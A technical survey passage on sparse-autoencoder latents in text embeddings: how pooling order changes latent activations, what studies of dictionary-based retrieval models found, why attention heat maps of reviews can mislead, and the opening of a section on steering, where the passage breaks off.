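Suppose a review has three tokens, and a latent's values on them before ReLU (its pre-activations) are −2, 1 and 0.4. If the token vectors are averaged before encoding, the latent's pre-activation is the average of these three values, −0.2, because the encoder computes a dot product and adds a constant. ReLU turns this into zero, so the latent is off. If the dictionary encodes each token before averaging, ReLU gives 0, 1 and 0.4, which average 0.47, so the latent is on. The token vectors, the encoder and the pooling rule are the same in both cases.

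| Pooling rule | Pool the vectors, then encode | Encode the tokens, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.47 |
| Attention with weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Maximum | depends on the full vectors | 1 |

Let $P$ be the sum of the positive pre-activations divided by the number of tokens, and let $N$ be the same for the absolute values of the negative ones. Encoding first gives $P$, while pooling first gives $P-N$, or zero if $P-N$ is negative. The gap is therefore the smaller of $P$ and $N$. In the example, $P$ is 0.47 and $N$ is 0.67, so pooling first gives zero instead of 0.47. The two orders agree only if the pre-activations don't have mixed signs.

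With TopK, pooling first can give a latent a higher value than encoding first, which is impossible with ReLU. Take two tokens, three latents and $k=1$. Latents A, B and C have pre-activations of 1.0, 0 and 0.8 on one token, and 0, 1.0 and 0.8 on the other. Encoding the tokens separately activates A on the first and B on the second, but never C. The average vector has pre-activations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so only C is active. A mildly disappointed tone might behave like C if it affects every token a little but is never the strongest property of any one. Encoding the pooled vector would then be the better way to find it.

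Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compared the two orders on the language model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They trained one dictionary on single token vectors and another on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Both had 65,536 latents and used the same billion tokens of text. They then drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and counted those for which the passages that activated them most strongly shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. These made up 34.8% of the latents drawn from the dictionary trained on averages and 17.2% of those from the one trained on tokens.

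They also searched each dictionary for a single latent that detects backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait" from the test passages, the latent from the dictionary trained on averages still detected 66% of the passages, while those from two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. With the cue words left in, a token-level dictionary had the best overall detection rate for reasoning.

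A complaint about cold soup that contains no word like "disappointed" poses a similar problem, so this result favours pooling first for a sentiment latent. But the result concerns backtracking in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which is not an embedding model, so it may not carry over to sentiment in embedding models. The dictionaries also learned to reconstruct different things, so the order of operations may not explain the whole gap.

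A third dictionary in the study predicts the average vector of a neighbouring passage from the same document, which favours properties that both passages share. When searching for a passage's neighbour among texts with little shared wording, it placed the right one in the top five 77.0% of the time, against 64.1% for the best token-level dictionary. In a consistently angry review, the opinion in one passage would also help predict the neighbouring passage, so this objective might encourage a polarity latent, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on reviews.

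### What survives mean pooling

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, tracked individual dictionary entries through the averaging step. They used three sentence embedding models and 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English with grammatical annotations. Their main analysis covers a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The dictionary for this model has 64 directions, or "atoms", far fewer than the 384 numbers in the model's vectors.

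The dictionary was supervised, so its training loss did more than reward accurate reconstruction of the token vectors and penalise large codes. It also rewarded codes from which a classifier could predict each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words. Another term tied the code to the word's vector from before the model added context. In most of the listed training runs with 64 atoms and a linear encoder, the F1 score was about 0.8 for parts of speech and at most 0.42 for grammatical relations.

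If each token vector $x_t$ is a weighted sum of atoms $d_k$ with activations $z_{t,k}$, the average vector $s$ is a weighted sum of the same atoms:

$$s=\frac1T\sum_t x_t=\sum_k \bar z_k d_k,\qquad \bar z_k=\frac1T\sum_t z_{t,k}$$

Averaging keeps the atoms separate but removes information about which tokens each atom was active on and how strongly. In a ten-token sentence, an atom with an activation of 0.2 on every token and an atom with 2.0 on one token and zero on the rest both average 0.2.

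To measure how much an atom matters in the result, Tehenan and colleagues multiply its average activation by its alignment with the pooled vector:

$$a_k=\bar z_k\,\langle d_k,s\rangle$$

If the reconstruction is exact, these contributions add up to $\langle s,s\rangle$, the squared length of $s$, so each is a share of that total. A share can be negative. Suppose atom 1 points along (1, 0) with an average activation of 0.5, and atom 2 points along (−0.6, 0.8) with an average activation of 0.25. The pooled vector is (0.35, 0.20). Atom 1 contributes 0.175 and atom 2 contributes −0.0125, because atom 2's main effect is to cancel part of atom 1. An atom can therefore be active throughout a sentence and still have a near-zero or negative share.

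A few atoms dominated the pooled vectors. Atom 5, which activates on numbers such as "400", and atom 58, whose top words include "technical", "major" and "cool", contributed little. Tehenan and colleagues call atom 58 adjectival in one place and adverbial in another, but 92% of its activity is on adjectives that modify a noun. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most among parts of speech, as did the sentence's root, subjects and objects among grammatical relations. This is probably partly because they are common, since the method assigns an atom's contribution to word classes according to how often they activate it.

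The weak result for atom 58 could matter for sentiment, because reviewers often express opinions through adjectives. But in "the room was dirty", standard grammatical annotation treats "dirty" as the root, which is one of the strongest categories. A small share of the vector's length can also be enough to separate praise from complaint. The study's labels were all grammatical, so it can't show whether the weak result affects sentiment. It also tested only mean pooling and lists maximum and attention pooling as future work.

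### Adding up token latents

Clavié and colleagues encode every token, add up each latent's activations over the text and take the square root:

$$w_j=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_{t,j}}$$

They treat the result like the number of times a word occurs and rank documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. The square root reduces the effect of repetition, and BM25 corrects for document length. Maximum pooling did slightly but consistently worse. They attribute this to the fact that it ignores repeated weaker activations.

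Summed latents scored higher than ordinary embeddings on a suite of 15 search tasks, by a sizeable margin for the model Contriever (0.474 against 0.415) and a tiny one for Nomic (0.526 against 0.521). Contriever gained far more on LIMIT, a benchmark with simple queries about long lists of people's attributes, where the share of relevant documents placed in the first 20 results rose from under 3% to 51%. Much of the detail in Contriever's token vectors is therefore unavailable to a search that compares single pooled vectors. *Dense Retrievers Know More Than They Can Express*, a post from Mixedbread, the company behind the method, attributes this more to the way single vectors are compared than to the vectors themselves. The experiment changes both the pooling and the comparison, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

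A language model sorted the latents into three types. According to Mixedbread, about 57% respond to a broad topic, 33% to a particular word and 10% to a narrow concept such as buying. The scheme had no category for tone, so a sentiment latent would have fallen into one of these three.

BM25 would also make poor use of a common polarity latent. It weights each latent by

$$\text{IDF}=\log\frac{M-m+0.5}{m+0.5}$$

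where $M$ is the number of documents and $m$ the number in which the latent is active. For a latent that is active on half of all reviews, the fraction is 1 and the weight is zero. This suits a search for rare subjects, but it would remove a latent that divided a collection evenly into praise and complaint.

### Taking the maximum

Jiang and colleagues use maximum pooling, which keeps each latent's highest activation across a text's tokens. They get the activations by running the text through Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B and encoding the token vectors of one layer with a dictionary of 65,536 latents. To group texts by a chosen property, they keep only the latents whose labels resemble a key phrase and record whether each one is active.

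In a test on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, this method could group the paragraphs by each of these properties, whereas ordinary embeddings grouped them by topic. So a set of latents with suitable labels can preserve sentiment after maximum pooling, but the test doesn't show that one latent would be enough. Sentiment is also probably plainer in synthetic paragraphs than in real reviews.

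Jiang and colleagues also searched for texts by properties not stated in the text. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about such loops, while the latents returned a text that repeated itself. An article about bad reviews differs from a bad review in the same way. Across six collections, the latents generally matched or beat the other search methods, and did best on texts similar to the chat data used to train the dictionary.

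The main risk of using the maximum is that it becomes less reliable as texts get longer. If a complaint latent activates by mistake on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, a favourable review of 200 tokens has an 18% chance of at least one false activation, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Ignoring activations below a threshold would help if false activations are mostly weak, and there is some support for this. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes weaker activations as commonly noisier and gives the example of a latent whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones concern international conflict in general.

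Recording only whether a latent is active also discards the strength of an opinion. Gallifant and colleagues summed each latent's activations over tokens, then recorded only whether it was active, and still got good classification results. In some settings, they got better results by keeping the activation values of each token's 20 or 50 strongest latents.

SPLARE, a search model from the Korean company Naver's European laboratory, combines maximum pooling with further training. Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, place an existing dictionary of about 131,000 latents inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B and compute

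$$u_j=\max_t\,\log\big(1+\text{ReLU}(w_{t,j})\big)$$

where $w_{t,j}$ is latent $j$'s value on token $t$. The logarithm compresses large values, so an activation of 1 becomes 0.69 and an activation of 10 only 2.40. They then train the language model for search while the dictionary stays fixed. A text can activate a few thousand latents after pooling, so by default the model keeps at most 40 for a query and 400 for a document.

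On a multilingual set of search tasks, SPLARE scored 62.3, compared with 61.7 for an otherwise similar model that uses vocabulary entries instead of latents. The best embedding model in the comparison, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 70.9. SPLARE lost only 2% of its score on English tasks when pruned to 100 latents per document, while the vocabulary model lost over 6%.

The labels were less reliable. For a Tamil query about Indians who died under British rule, the latents that matched it to a passage on the British Indian Army included sensible ones for India, colonial powers and military casualties. But the third strongest was labelled "descriptions that contrast traditional experiences with unique local accommodation". The label may always have been poor, or search training may have changed the token vectors, and therefore what activates the latent, while the label stayed the same.

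### A dictionary inside the pooling layer

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Embed*, describe an embedding model built on the language model Mistral 7B. Between its last layer and the final average is a "latent attention" layer with 512 trainable vectors. The researchers call these vectors latents and refer to them as a dictionary. The layer compares each token vector $x_t$ with every latent $v_j$, turns the results into weights, and replaces the token vector with a weighted sum of latents. For one set of weights, the calculation is

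$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot v_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{512}e^{x_t\cdot v_i}},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{512}\alpha_{t,j}v_j,\qquad s=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(o_t)$$

The layer has eight "heads", each with its own weights, so every token has eight weights per latent. The function $g$ is a small network of two linear steps with a nonlinear step between them. It processes each token separately, and the model averages its outputs to get the embedding.

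In ordinary attention pooling, the weights add up to 1 across the tokens and determine how much each token counts. In NV-Embed, they add up to 1 across the latents and determine how the model represents each token. The final average then weights all tokens equally. Some tokens may still influence the embedding more than others, because $g$ can produce longer vectors for them.

These latents differ from those of a sparse autoencoder in three ways. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, and the training includes no sparsity penalty, so every latent is active to some degree on every token. The layer has no reconstruction loss, because its latents develop through the same contrastive training as the rest of the model. A latent also has no fixed direction in the final embedding, because the effect of increasing it depends on how $g$ transforms the whole mixture.

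The training data included reviews with sentiment labels. The researchers list 20,000 Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, 40,000 Amazon reviews with ratings, 24,000 IMDB film reviews and 27,000 tweets labelled by sentiment. For tasks with two classes, they used the name of the right class as the matching text and the name of the other as the non-matching text, so the contrastive loss directly trained the model to separate positive from negative text. A latent that tracks positivity would therefore be much less surprising in this model than in a dictionary trained without labels, like the one for Yelp.

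The latent attention layer improves the embeddings slightly. In the second version of the model, the average score over 56 tasks was 72.31 with latent attention and 71.71 with plain mean pooling. On the 12 classification tasks, the scores were 90.37 and 89.49. A version with ordinary self-attention and the same kind of small network averaged 71.61, so the extra network alone doesn't explain the gain. The finished embeddings also separate positive from negative reviews with 97.7% accuracy on the Amazon polarity task, but that accuracy was measured on the whole embedding and doesn't show how much any one of the 512 latents contributes.

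### What happens to a mixed review

The pooling rules differ most on reviews that contain both praise and complaints. The table uses invented pre-activations for a complaint latent, which are negative for praise and positive for complaints.

| Review | Pre-activations | Average the vectors, then encode | Mean of activations | Sum of activations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild complaint throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
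| Praise with one sharp complaint | −1, −1, −0.5, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus four neutral tokens | −1, −1, −0.5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging the token vectors before computing the latent lets the praise cancel the complaint, so the latent doesn't detect the one sharp remark. The mean and the sum of the latent's activations leave out the praise, and each has the same value for the first two reviews. The maximum makes the mostly favourable review look four times as negative as the one that complains throughout. Neutral tokens halve the mean but leave the sum and the maximum unchanged.

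With attention pooling of the vectors, the latent can be active or zero for the second review, depending on the weights. If the sharp complaint has a weight of 0.7 and the other three tokens 0.1 each, the latent's value is 1.15. If the complaint has a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, the value is zero. NV-Embed instead averages the vectors equally after the small network has processed them, so praise and complaint each count in proportion to their number of tokens.

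A praise latent that is the exact opposite of the complaint latent would solve part of the problem. The complaint latent's mean activation minus the praise latent's equals the average pre-activation, which is −0.125 for the second review, or slightly favourable. The two means, taken separately, would also show that the review contains both praise and complaint. Subtracting the maxima instead gives $2-1=1$, which indicates a clear complaint.

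Real token vectors are less independent than these examples suggest, because each one depends on the surrounding text. In "lovely room, but the receptionist was rude", the vector for "but" may already reflect both opinions, and a sentiment latent could activate on it. A researcher looking for every review with a serious complaint still has reason to prefer the maximum, while the difference between the means should be closer to what a star rating measures.

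## What does an attention-pooled picture of a latent show, and what does it leave out?

A latent's single value for a whole review doesn't show which words produced it. Researchers often add a heat map, a copy of the text in which darker shading marks the words that supposedly matter most. In an attention-pooled picture, the shading comes from the weights that the model uses to combine its token vectors. The model uses the same weights for every latent, so dark shading on "filthy" may have nothing to do with a latent that is supposed to track complaints, even though it looks like confirmation.

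### Three quantities behind the colour

To make the picture, a researcher runs the review through the model and records one number per token, which can be the token's pooling weight $\alpha_t$, the latent's activation $a_t$ on that token, or the product $\alpha_t a_t$. If the model has split a word into several tokens, the researcher combines their numbers. Each word's number is then converted into a shade.

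The weight determines how much the token's vector counts in the pooled result. The activation measures how strongly the latent responds to that vector. The product is the amount that the token adds to the latent's value for the whole review, and only the products add up to that value. Here is an invented review with three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Activation | Product | Share of the latent's value |
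|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 41% |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 24% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.85 | 100% |

The two tokens contribute almost equally to the latent's value of 0.85. A picture of the attention weights shades the second token seven times as dark as the first, while a picture of the activations shades the first six times as dark as the second. Shading each token by the product of its weight and activation would show how much it contributes.

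If the dictionary encodes the pooled vector rather than each token, the same arithmetic works with pre-activations, the values before ReLU or TopK. Multiplying each token's pre-activation by its weight and adding up the products gives the pooled pre-activation, as long as every step between pooling and the dictionary is linear. The products can be negative, so the picture needs one colour for tokens that raise the latent and another for tokens that lower it.

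The shading can also mislead, because many heat maps scale the numbers within each text. The darkest word is then equally dark whether its product is 2 or 0.02, so a review that barely activates the latent looks like one that activates it strongly. Using one scale for all reviews and printing the latent's total next to each text would avoid this.

For many embedding models, a picture of the pooling weights would be pointless. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so every token would have the same shade. Qwen3's embedding models use only the last token's vector, so only that token would be shaded.

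### One set of weights, thousands of latents

Suppose a second latent has activations of 0, 0 and 4 on the same three tokens. Its value is $0.2\times4=0.80$, close to the first latent's 0.85, but all of it comes from the third token. The picture of the weights is the same for both latents, and would be the same for a latent that is inactive on every token, because the weights add up to 1 whatever the latent's activations are.

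Attention inside language models has a related problem, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues describe in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). An attention step adds up weighted vectors, so a token's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds a vector of length 2, twice as long as the one added by a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

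Kobayashi and colleagues measured both weight and vector length in BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Commas, full stops and the markers that BERT adds to each text had very large weights but generally contributed little. For the marker that separates paragraphs, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. Vector length also correlated strongly with how rare a word was (0.75), while weight had almost no correlation with it (0.06). A picture of BERT's weights would therefore exaggerate how much punctuation and common words contribute.

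A picture of one latent also has to account for direction, so multiplying by length is not enough. A long vector at right angles to the latent's direction adds a lot to the embedding but nothing to the latent. The activation, or pre-activation, takes direction into account.

The weights in NV-Embed's pooling layer instead measure how much each token draws on each latent. If a latent has a weight of 0.6 for "terrible", it makes up 60% of the mixture that replaces the word's vector. Shading the words by their weights for a latent would show which tokens use it, but not how much each token affects the finished embedding.

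### Early pictures of reviews

The best-known early heat maps of reviews come from Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Its embedding is a table with 30 rows rather than a single vector. Each row is a sum of the token vectors, weighted by its own set of weights. To make one picture per review, they added up the 30 sets of weights and rescaled the result to sum to 1.

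The pictures show five one-star and five five-star reviews, drawn at random from those on which the network was more than 80% confident. In most of the short reviews, the shading covers the phrases that express a strong opinion, but in longer ones it misses some. In one favourable review, much of the weight falls on "so much fun" and little on the recommendation or the praise for the food. Choosing only extreme, confident cases also leaves out middling and mixed reviews, where it would be hardest to tell from the text alone what the network relied on.

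The sharpness of these pictures is partly a product of the training loss, which includes the penalty

$$P=\|AA^{\top}-I\|_F^2$$

where $A$ holds the weights, with one row per set and one column per token. The entries of $AA^{\top}$ off the diagonal measure how much two sets overlap, and the penalty pushes them towards 0. An entry on the diagonal is the sum of one set's squared weights, which the penalty pushes towards 1. That sum is 1 only if all the weight is on one token. Spread equally over four tokens, it is 0.25. Training therefore directly rewards weights that concentrate on a few words. The penalty did raise accuracy from 61.74% to 64.21%, so the concentration isn't merely cosmetic, but a sharp picture is what this loss would tend to produce in any case.

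Lin and colleagues treat each weight as the token's contribution to the embedding, but this leaves out the token's vector. Summing the 30 sets of weights also hides which rows a word's weight comes from. The part of the network that predicts the rating can depend more on some rows than others, so a word may be dark because of rows that hardly affect the prediction.

Separate sets of attention weights can give different pictures of the same text. *Improving Review Representations with User Attention and Product Attention for Sentiment Classification* (2018) uses one set for the reviewer's preferences and another for the product's qualities. In a Yelp review that begins "we love the ambiance", the first set gives most weight to "love" and the second to "cool", a later description of the place. Each weight still applies to a whole vector, which could contain thousands of latents.

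### Attention finds emotional words of both kinds

A pooling weight is never negative, so its sign can't distinguish praise from complaint. The evidence suggests that its size doesn't either, because the weight is large for both.

Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, trained a network with six attention layers and a final attention-pooling step. They then traced attention from the pooled vector back to the input words, starting with one unit and dividing it at each layer among the positions below in proportion to that layer's weights. They did this for film-review sentences (SST) and transcripts of people telling stories from their lives.

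They averaged each word's score over the test texts and compared it with a lexicon in which volunteers had rated almost 14,000 words from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). If $V_w$ is a word's rating and $A_w$ its attention score, the regression is

$$A_w=b_0+b_1V_w+b_2V_w^2$$

A positive $b_2$ means a U-shaped curve, with high scores at both ends of the scale. The estimates were 0.283 for the film sentences and 0.242 for the life stories, both clearly different from zero. A picture based on these scores would tend to shade "wonderful" and "horrible" alike, showing the intensity of sentiment rather than its polarity.

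The tracing leaves out the parts of each layer that transform a vector without moving attention between positions, and the connections that carry a token's vector past the attention step. Its scores therefore don't fully account for how a word affects the output. Wu and colleagues reply that gradient-based scores, which include those parts, showed no such U-shape. That supports their claim that attention weights contain information about emotional words, but it doesn't show that the network's predictions depend on those words to the same degree.

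### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers began to openly dispute whether high attention weights identify the words responsible for an output. Most of the experiments used recurrent networks that classify a text from an attention-weighted sum of token vectors, so they are fairly directly relevant to attention-pooled embeddings.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain a prediction. One is that they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient (how much the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input vector) and leave-one-out (how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted). On IMDB film reviews, the ranking of words by attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with the ranking by gradient and about 0.30 with the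 ranking by leave-one-out, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other much more closely.

Second, different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found that the prediction often barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the original weights concentrate on "waste" and the alternative ones on "was", yet both give a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive.

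In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Their main networks apply attention first to words and then to sentences, and they tested the sentence weights on reviews from Yelp, Amazon and IMDB and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. They then removed items one by one until the prediction changed. In every network that gave its token vectors context, removing items in order of gradient took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of attention did.

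In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations but object to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its weights with a trained component, whereas Jain and Wallace set them by hand for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weights can give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter see attention as one possible explanation among others.

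The same thing happens with a latent. In the three-token example, weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 give $0+0.15+0.70=0.85$, the same value as the original weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. So the latent's value alone can't show which tokens it came from, although the products are still correct for the weights the model used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the weights were still useful, they gave them to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

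| Weights given to the simpler model | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performs better with the original attention weights than with weights it learns itself, and the alternative weights seriously harm its performance. This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights identify useful words, but weaker evidence that the original network's prediction depended on those words. The network trained to produce the alternative weights made almost the same predictions without favouring them.

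*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises this test as well. A network that has to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, will probably use similar patterns in the text, so the search covers fewer alternatives. And unless we know which explanations are plausible for a text, we can't tell whether very different weights are a trick or a second valid explanation.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared networks that read one text with networks that relate two. A network trained with equal attention weights lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on IMDB sentiment classification, but 41.8 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention is almost dispensable for sentiment in these networks, so changing it has little effect. Similarly, *Revisiting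 Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training networks with alternative attention weights worked for classification but failed for question answering and sentence-pair tasks.

Vashishth and colleagues also had people judge whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB, people judged the words relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled ones. Shuffling the weights lowered the share of correct predictions only from 91% to 84%. An attention picture can therefore look sensible even if the prediction would have been much the same with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it describes what the model did, and they conclude that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

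These experiments have not settled whether attention weights are dependable, and the overview *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) still presents Jain and Wallace's two tests as a challenge to them. Some dictionary methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid the problem because they have no pooling weights to interpret. Tehenan and colleagues calculate contributions from activations and directions under mean pooling, and Clavié and colleagues add up token activations.

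Part of the dispute can be settled for a latent, because its pooled pre-activation is a weighted sum and the products show exactly how much each token vector adds. A classifier can turn the pooled vector into a prediction in more complicated ways. Even for a latent, the products don't show how much each word adds, because a token's vector also depends on the surrounding words.

### Why colour can fall on the wrong word

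By the time a model pools its token vectors, each vector contains information from the surrounding text. For example, Lee and colleagues put a task instruction before each query to NV-Embed, then leave the instruction's tokens out of the average. These tokens have a pooling weight of zero, but they still affect the embedding through the vectors of the other tokens.

Several attention studies suggest that context is one reason attention weights poorly match the importance of input words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. When Serrano and Smith did the same, attention identified important items about as well as gradients did, or better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention agrees better with the importance of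 the contextual vectors than with that of the input words. An attention-pooled picture prints each contextual vector's weight over the corresponding input word.

The clearest evidence on where language models represent sentiment comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They looked for a direction that separates positive from negative words in the token vectors of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. One method placed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives in a template sentence about a film, sorted their vectors into two clusters, and took the line between the cluster centres as the direction.

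They then coloured each token by how far its vector extends along this direction, with blue for positive and red for negative. The colour shows something like a signed activation rather than a pooling weight, so it can separate praise from complaint. They used GPT-4 to classify the sentiment of tokens from the most extreme 0.1% at each end, using the first layer of GPT-2 small. Its labels matched the colours for 78 to 89% of these tokens, depending on how they had found the direction. Most tokens lie in the middle of the range and are neutral.

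But some of the sentiment was on tokens that express none, such as commas, full stops and nouns like "movie". These tokens held sentiment from earlier words, and later parts of the model read it from them. On SST, removing the sentiment direction from the token vectors reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 76%. Removing it only at commas caused a 36% reduction, nearly half as large. An accurate picture of a sentiment latent in such a model might therefore be darkest on a comma.

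This is compatible with the finding that punctuation contributes little in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the whole vector a token contributes, and a short vector can still contain most of the sentiment. The models also process text differently. GPT-2 and Pythia read from left to right, so the vector for "dirty" can't reflect anything after it, and a comma may be the first position where the model can use the whole clause. Like BERT, NV-Embed lets every token draw on the text in both directions, so there is less reason for sentiment to gather at the end of a clause. It is an open question where sentiment gathers in embedding models.

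A token's contribution to a latent can differ from the word's effect on it, as this invented example shows. Suppose a model uses mean pooling, and a complaint latent has the following activations on the phrase "dirty room" and a comma, giving it a value of 1.0. The last column assumes that deleting "dirty" sets the other two activations to zero, and that deleting "room" or the comma leaves the remaining activations unchanged.

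| Token | Activation | Product | Latent's value after deleting the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| room | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| comma | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The products make the comma darkest, which correctly shows where the latent's value is located. Deleting words singles out "dirty", the only word the complaint depends on. Deleting "room" even raises the value, because the average then covers fewer tokens.

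Deletion also has weaknesses. In "dirty, filthy room", removing either adjective may change little because the other remains. A text with a word missing may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, and each deletion requires another run of the model. Tehenan and colleagues object that tracing similarity scores back to the input words takes so much computation that researchers have to stop at an arbitrary intermediate layer.

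### Negation and mixed reviews

Negation is a special case of context. Tigges and colleagues tracked 27 negated words through GPT-2 small, including "fail" and "doubt" in "You never fail. Don't doubt it." Both words were on the negative side of the sentiment direction in the first layer and on the positive side by the tenth. Between 78% and 100% of the 27 words changed sides, depending on the method used to find the direction. The same "fail" can therefore be red in a picture of an early layer and blue in a picture of a late one.

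For an embedding, the relevant vectors are those just before pooling. If the model has handled the negation in "the room was not dirty", a complaint latent will be weak on "dirty", and the picture of the products will correctly leave the word pale, but it won't show that "not" is the reason. A picture of the weights could easily make "dirty" dark, as it would in an actual complaint, so the reader can't tell from it whether the model took the negation into account.

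Mixed reviews cause a similar problem. Vashishth and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film great but says it is "too bad" it isn't available on home video. The three words with the highest weights are "great", "too" and "bad". The picture shows that the network gave high weight to the opinions, but not how it combined them or whether it classified the review as positive or negative.

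The products can show this if they keep their sign. In the earlier example of praise with one sharp complaint, mean pooling gives products of −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and 0.5. They sum to −0.125, so the latent is off if the dictionary encodes the pooled vector. A picture that uses different colours for positive and negative products shows that the praise slightly outweighs the sharp complaint. Leaving out the negative products would show only the complaint and wrongly suggest that the latent is active.

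With TopK, even the signed picture can be incomplete, because a reader can't tell from a latent's own products whether other latents had larger values and kept it out of the top $k$. The picture should therefore also show whether the latent was in the top $k$ and how large a value it needed to get there.

### How close published pictures come

Several published works come close to picturing one embedding latent on a review, but each lacks part of it. Lin and colleagues show real reviews, but their colours combine 30 sets of pooling weights and don't show latents. Tigges and colleagues colour tokens by a single sentiment direction, but the direction comes from language models rather than an embedding model, and their printed examples are web texts and the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. They also warn that such pictures can produce the same illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found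 in BERT, so they add statistical tests.

Tehenan and colleagues do work with embedding models. Their method yields an activation for each token and each dictionary entry, so it could produce the required picture with little change, but they applied it to grammar in the Brown corpus. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (Felhi, 2023) uses attention to encode sentences into several latent variables and includes an experiment on Yelp data. The model generates text, and its variables are meant to separate syntactic roles rather than track sentiment. The Yelp dictionary of Movva and colleagues has latents that predict ratings, but it encodes finished embeddings from OpenAI. These come without token vectors, so the only way to colour individual words is to change the text and embed it again.

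## What happens when a latent is switched off or turned up?

A heat map can show which words a latent responds to, but not what the latent does in the embedding. Researchers test that by changing the latent's activation and observing the effect, a method called steering. In text embeddings, they have mostly steered searches by topic and, in one larger study, by language. Steering can give better evidence than correlation, but many published results are single cases, and the larger experiments lack some important comparisons.

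### Why correlation isn't enough

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which correlation is misleading. A vector has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output is the second one. The first coordinate correlates perfectly with the output, so a regression predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising it alone doesn't change the output. Mentions of refunds in reviews could be like the first coordinate if nearly every review that mentions one is negative. A refund latent would then predict low ratings, but turning it up might only bring up texts about refunds.

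They also switched off single latents in four language models. When the output changed, a regression on the latent's activation correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17 to 35% of cases, depending on the model, while a prediction from the gradient was right in 91 to 97%. The gap would probably be smaller for text embeddings. Some of the regressions failed because the latent was active only on tokens that the regression didn't use, and a finished embedding has no separate tokens.

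Steering also means something different for an embedding. In a language model, many layers process the edited vector, so the outcome is hard to foresee. A finished embedding goes straight into similarity scores and classifiers. If the score is a dot product, adding $\delta$ times a direction $d_i$ to a query $q$ changes its score with a document $x$ by a known amount:

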